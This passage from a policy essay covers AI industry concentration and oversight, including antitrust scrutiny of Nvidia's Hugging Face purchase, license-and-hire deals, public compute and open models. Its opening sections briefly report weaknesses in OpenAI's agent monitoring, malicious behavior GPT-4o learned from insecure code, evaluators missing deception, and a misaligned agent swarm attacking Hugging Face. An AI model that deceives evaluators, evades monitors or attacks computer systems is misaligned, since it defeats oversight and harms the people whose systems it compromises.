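The evidence suggests that leading AI companies do not find every problem in their own systems. Outsiders discovered both the new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and the malicious behavior that GPT-4o learned from training on insecure code. Both cases involved real AI systems at one of the best-funded companies in the world, so they are more direct evidence than any theorem about hiring.

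But it shows only that outsiders add something. Nobody knows what fraction of serious flaws they catch, or how many of them OpenAI's own staff would have found a month later. Nor has anyone traced a serious failure to a shortage of independent experts. In both cases the outsiders also depended on access that OpenAI provided, and without it even many more experts might have found nothing.

### Misuse by many or abuse by few

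People who mainly fear terrorists and criminals tend to want fewer organizations to have powerful AI, while those who mainly fear dictators and corporate power tend to want more organizations to have it. The right answer depends partly on how much computing power the harm requires. A model that explains how to make a deadly virus could be disastrous on one person's computer. Replacing an army or a civil service would take a vast number of AI agents running at once, which only a large company or government could manage.

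A policy can therefore treat these dangers differently. It could restrict detailed help with biological weapons to a few vetted users, without letting any one group secretly direct a huge number of agents. The choice is harder for cyberattacks, because the same capability helps both attackers and defenders, and the danger grows with the number of agents someone runs. Amodei worries that in 6–12 months, a swarm that is more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and similarly misaligned, could take over computers across the whole internet.

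There is much more direct evidence of AI misuse by many actors than of AI-enabled coups. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals and groups associated with governments using AI in real cyberattacks, whereas the case for AI-enabled coups rests on history and expectations about future systems. This suggests that misuse is the more urgent problem, though not necessarily the worse one. A society can usually recover from a wave of cyberattacks, but it might never be able to remove a government that no longer needed human soldiers or officials.

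### Few developers and many overseers

Development of frontier AI can be concentrated without oversight being concentrated, and vice versa. Development is concentrated when few organizations build frontier models, and oversight is concentrated when few people can inspect those models and object to how a developer uses them.

Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets, but regulators in many countries decide whether the planes may fly. This arrangement can fail. Before two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's employees. But Boeing's influence over the US regulator did not give it control over the others. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day and the European Union a day later, both before the United States did.

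The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an airline crash is visible to everyone, while an AI company can keep an incident secret. But the example shows that a company can have very few competitors and still face several checks it does not control. Most arguments for having fewer AI developers are compatible with such checks. Racing depends on the number of developers and how close their capabilities are, and the spread of dangerous capabilities depends on who has the models. Neither gets worse when a second regulator reads a confidential safety report or another team of evaluators inspects a training run, as long as they keep the model's weights and the company's secrets secure.

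Oversight could also become too concentrated in an industry with many developers if they all relied on the same evaluator. METR, for example, has assessed internal models from four companies. If METR's methods cannot detect a particular kind of deception, models from all four could pass its evaluation with the same hidden flaw. A second evaluator that used different methods would reduce this risk, even if it were slightly less skilled than METR.

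## What can governments and research funders do, and does it work?

Governments can stop a dominant company from buying something its rivals and outside researchers depend on, or they can pay for alternatives the company doesn't own. Competition authorities mostly try to stop such purchases, while research funders can only support alternatives, by providing computing time, open models and money for shared software.

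### What an authority has to prove

American law forbids a company from buying another if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement. After reporting a large deal, companies usually have to wait 30 days before completing it. An agency that has doubts can issue a "second request", a demand for documents that extends the wait, often by months. The agency has to win in court to block the deal.

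If the two companies are rivals, the agency can start from their market shares. A merger between firms with *a* and *b* percent of a market raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

US antitrust agencies measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a firm with 30% of the market that buys one with 10% adds 600 points. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The companies then have to rebut that presumption.

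Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds almost nothing to the index, because Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face runs a website. The relevant test is in the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 5*, which covers mergers that give a firm its rivals' sensitive information or let it limit access to a product, service or "route to market" that they use. JD Supra's *What You Need to Know* lists ways a firm can limit access without shutting rivals out entirely, such as making the product worse for them or less compatible with what they sell. Slow support for AMD's chips on Hugging Face could qualify.

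But the agency has to show that Nvidia would be able to do this and would have something to gain from it. Nvidia's argument that a biased Hugging Face would lose its users is therefore also a legal defense. A draft of the guidelines presumed harm whenever a company controlled more than half of an input its rivals used, which would have made the agency's job easier. The agencies deleted that presumption from the final version, according to PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines*.

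Judges don't have to follow the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2023. Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* notes that some of their theories closely resemble ones courts had recently rejected. In 2018, for example, a judge let AT&T buy Time Warner despite the Justice Department's argument that AT&T would charge rival television companies more for channels such as CNN. The FTC did better against Illumina, which sells machines for reading DNA and had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests that need such machines. In December 2023 an appeals court accepted that Illumina could hold back Grail's competitors, although it told the FTC to reconsider the long-term supply contracts Illumina had offered them. Illumina then gave up Grail. Those competitors had no good substitute for Illumina's machines, whereas a laboratory that has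 a dispute with Hugging Face can post its model elsewhere, though it would lose some of its audience.

### Why license-and-hire deals escape

Companies have to report large purchases of shares and assets. In American practice, an exclusive license counts as an asset because nobody else can then use the technology, but a non-exclusive license doesn't. Hiring people isn't a purchase. An agency may therefore learn about a license-and-hire deal only after it is complete.

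In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would investigate acquihires, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). By June he had told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing legal tools were good enough.

The ban on harmful acquisitions applies whether or not a company had to report the deal. Under the reporting rules, the agencies must look at a deal's substance if the parties designed it to avoid reporting. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia in March that its deal with Groq "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". In a separate letter, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both agencies to review such deals as they would any merger.

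The penalties for failing to report a deal are weak, though. The maximum fine was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A full year of fines would come to $19 million, or 0.1% of the lower price reported for the Groq deal. Stanciuc thinks the Justice Department is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Undoing it would also be hard, because no court would order engineers to return to their old employer.

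### The inquiries into Nvidia

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden was president. According to Stan, who summarizes a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, officials recently asked whether Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions. 方 (2026) wrote in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that there was no public sign of a second request or a lawsuit at the end of October. This suggests the department was still gathering information.

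鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the inquiry also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai and its deal with Groq. Officials are examining whether Nvidia avoided a review of the Groq deal, and also whether it offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too. JD Supra explains that linking sales in this way can raise monopolization concerns. A monopolization case is a more promising way to deal with license-and-hire arrangements than merger law, because the department would not have to prove that the Groq deal was really a merger, but it would take longer. Such inquiries often last for years and may never lead to a lawsuit, according to 鲍.

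LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia could also face an antitrust suit over the financing it arranges to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips.

The French case is further along. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023, and the following year the competition authority warned that the AI industry had become dependent on CUDA. In July 2026 its chief investigator said, "We are nearing the end of the investigation," but gave no date for a ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The authority does not appear to have issued a decision by early December. It is still interested in the subject, and on December 4 it co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials in Paris on key inputs into AI, according to Autorité de la concurrence's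 *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Hugging Face's revenue is almost certainly too low to trigger an automatic European Commission review of the deal. A national authority with power over the deal could refer it to the Commission, as Italy did with the purchase of Run:ai. The Commission cleared that purchase without conditions in December 2024, after finding that customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai's software.

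Britain has the most flexible rules. Its Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's license from Inflection and mass hiring of its staff counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Since January 2025 the authority can also examine purchases by a company with at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British sales, even if the target isn't a competitor. Nvidia could well meet that test, but no British inquiry into Hugging Face appears to be public.

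### Whether promises hold after a merger

Authorities often approve a deal in return for promises about how the buyer will behave, and such promises have a mixed record. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp's, but two years later it began doing so. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information but let it keep WhatsApp, which it had bought for $19 billion.

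Formal conditions are stronger, but they protect people only on the points they cover. When Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one computer do the work of several, it promised the Commission ten years of compatibility with a rival's hardware. After closing the deal in 2023, Broadcom stopped selling permanent licenses and bundled its products. European cloud companies complained that their bills had risen many times over, but the condition could not help them because it covered only hardware compatibility.

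Nvidia accepted conditions to get China's approval for its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. They included supplying Chinese customers fairly and not forcing them to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions. By then American export controls prevented Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and in November the White House said China had agreed to drop its cases against American chip companies. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Nvidia's good faith.

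GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, is the closest precedent for Hugging Face and a fairly reassuring one. Microsoft bought it for $7.5 billion in 2018. The Commission approved the deal without conditions because it expected that Microsoft would lose more than it gained if it closed the site to rivals' tools. GitHub still hosts competitors' projects, and since 2024 its coding assistant has offered models from Anthropic and Google. But GitHub became less independent in 2025, when its chief executive left and Microsoft moved it into its AI division.

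In a 2017 study of its past merger remedies, the FTC rated all of those for mergers between suppliers and customers as successes. However, the study included only a handful of these, and the agency was evaluating its own decisions.

### The deal that authorities stopped

When Nvidia tried to buy Arm in 2020, it also promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone and to keep rivals' confidential plans away from its own staff. Britain's competition authority doubted that anyone could write rules to cover every way Nvidia might favor itself, or check whether Nvidia was following them. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, while the European Commission was running an in-depth investigation. Nvidia dropped the deal two months later, and Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

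Neither company suffered much. Arm went public in September 2023 at a valuation of about $54 billion, well above the $40 billion Nvidia had offered, and Nvidia kept designing processors with Arm's technology. Nobody can know what Arm would have developed with Nvidia's money. Independence also did not keep Arm neutral for good, since the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Arm planned to make its own chips, which would compete with some of its customers.

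Arm was an easier case than Hugging Face. Arm's customers had built products around its designs and could not quickly switch, and some were large enough to complain in several countries at once. Students and small laboratories have the most to lose from a biased Hugging Face, but they are unlikely to hire antitrust lawyers, so an authority that waits for complaints will hear mainly from AMD and the big cloud companies.

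### Public computing

A successful merger case does not give researchers more chips. In 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics computing power and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute every 19 days in 2026.

The country got a pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started in January 2024. The pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by mid-2025. Much of its capacity came from existing government supercomputers and from donations, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Those donations leave some teams dependent on industry funding. In 2025 the NSF sought an organization to run a permanent version and offered up to $35 million over five years, which pays for coordination but not for a large stock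 of chips.

Europe has built more. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. JUPITER in Germany cost about €500 million and has about 24,000. Isambard-AI has 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and JUPITER has 1.4%. AI researchers share both machines with climate scientists, chemists and others.

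So public computing can't produce a rival to GPT-6, but it doesn't need to, because most academic work is far smaller. Khandelwal and colleagues showed how to train a billion-parameter model on four chips in 18 days. That run would take 1,728 chip-hours, or about $5,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. One year of the original NAIRR budget would pay for tens of thousands of such runs, but it would not give researchers access to the internals of closed models, which is not for sale.

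Nobody seems to have measured whether the pilot changed what researchers publish or persuaded any of them to stay at a university. The closest evidence is from Amy Apon and colleagues (2015), who found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, physics and civil engineering, but not in computer science. Their data come from before deep learning made chips so important to computer science, so the result could easily be different today. An agency could measure the pilot's effect cheaply by choosing at random among applications of similar quality and comparing what the winners and losers publish over the next few years.

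Isambard-AI and JUPITER both run on Nvidia chips, so public money intended to reduce dependence on a few companies goes largely to the most dominant one. Governments can avoid this by buying from AMD, as the owners of Finland's LUMI supercomputer did, if the software that researchers need runs well on AMD's chips.

### Public models

Ai2, which makes the fully open Olmo models, began with private money from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It won public support in August 2025, when the NSF committed $75 million to a five-year project to build open models for science. Nvidia committed another $77 million, slightly more than half of the total. The project is probably the largest American effort of its kind.

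In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more training than a university group could do on its own chips.

The benefit of public models is hard to measure, and no study has estimated how much of the research using their training data and checkpoints would not have happened without them. These models also go out of date quickly. If funders pay for one model and then stop, within a couple of years it will be useful mainly for historical study, so a steady budget probably matters more than a big launch.

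### Neutral foundations

Moving shared software to a neutral foundation is much cheaper, and its effect has been measured well in one case. Meta controlled PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, until September 2022, when it handed the project to the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle (2024) studied who contributed code before and after the move. Meta contributed less, chipmakers contributed more, and contributions from companies that only use PyTorch hardly changed. The chipmakers had presumably held back because a single company could change the rules and waste their investment.

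The same could happen with Slurm or with Hugging Face's Transformers library. AMD would have more reason to put engineers to work on Slurm if Nvidia no longer had the final say. But company contributions could fall, as Meta's did, and a foundation that owns the name and sets the rules does not necessarily pay anyone to fix bugs. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, one of the few public bodies that do pay for this work, had put more than €20 million into about 60 open-source projects by late 2024. Authorities could also make a transfer to a foundation a condition of approving a merger. A transfer would not need years of monitoring, as a promise of good behavior would.

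### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in London had clauses lasting up to a year, during which they were still paid. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

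Banning non-competes costs the government little and helps people change jobs. After Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that 11% more of these workers changed jobs and that new employees earned 4% more. The effect on independent research is probably small, because a company would rarely treat a university or a nonprofit evaluator as a competitor. A ban also makes license-and-hire deals easier, as it has in California.

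### A legal right to inspect

Three major proposals in the US Congress would set up government evaluations of frontier models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law as of December 4. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expand access, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could not dismiss them. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

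Government evaluators would be independent of the companies but not of the government, so they would be a poor safeguard against a president who wanted to misuse AI. A right of access for outside researchers would be a better safeguard. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers certain data. A similar rule could cover AI models, with universities or public bodies choosing which researchers qualify.

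### Whether blocked sales starve start-ups

Investors fund some start-ups in the hope of selling them to a large firm, so stricter merger review could leave new companies short of money. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found some support for this across many countries, where venture investment rose after governments made takeovers easier.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether opposing acquisitions works. Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 because of European objections. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over. Adobe dropped a $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma for similar reasons, but Figma sold shares to the public in 2025 at nearly the same valuation.

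Authorities can limit the damage by objecting to particular buyers rather than to sales in general. Hugging Face had other bidders, so if regulators blocked Nvidia's purchase, Hugging Face's shareholders would probably still get paid, though the price might be lower. Closer scrutiny of license-and-hire deals could even help investors and ordinary employees. If large firms no longer saved time by taking only the founders and the technology, they would have more reason to buy the whole company and pay all its shareholders.

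### National champions

Competition officials also work for governments that want their own country's AI companies to win. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop HPE from buying Juniper, a competing maker of network equipment, for $14 billion, but it settled days before the trial. Axios later reported that intelligence officials had argued that the merger would help American companies compete with China's Huawei.

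Nvidia matters far more to the US government than either of those companies. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face inquiry, the Justice Department declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he left amid a scandal, and cited the government's input. President Trump had pressed for his return, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that over a weekend administration officials worked out a strategy and gave the company assurances.

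The Justice Department's antitrust inquiry into Nvidia has continued under Trump, and 鲍 reports no sign that he is directly involved in it. The department is also leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia's chips, broke export controls. But suing Nvidia would be harder than investigating it, because the president has just helped to restore its chief executive. European authorities have less reason to protect a leading American company, although their governments are also waiting for Nvidia's chips.
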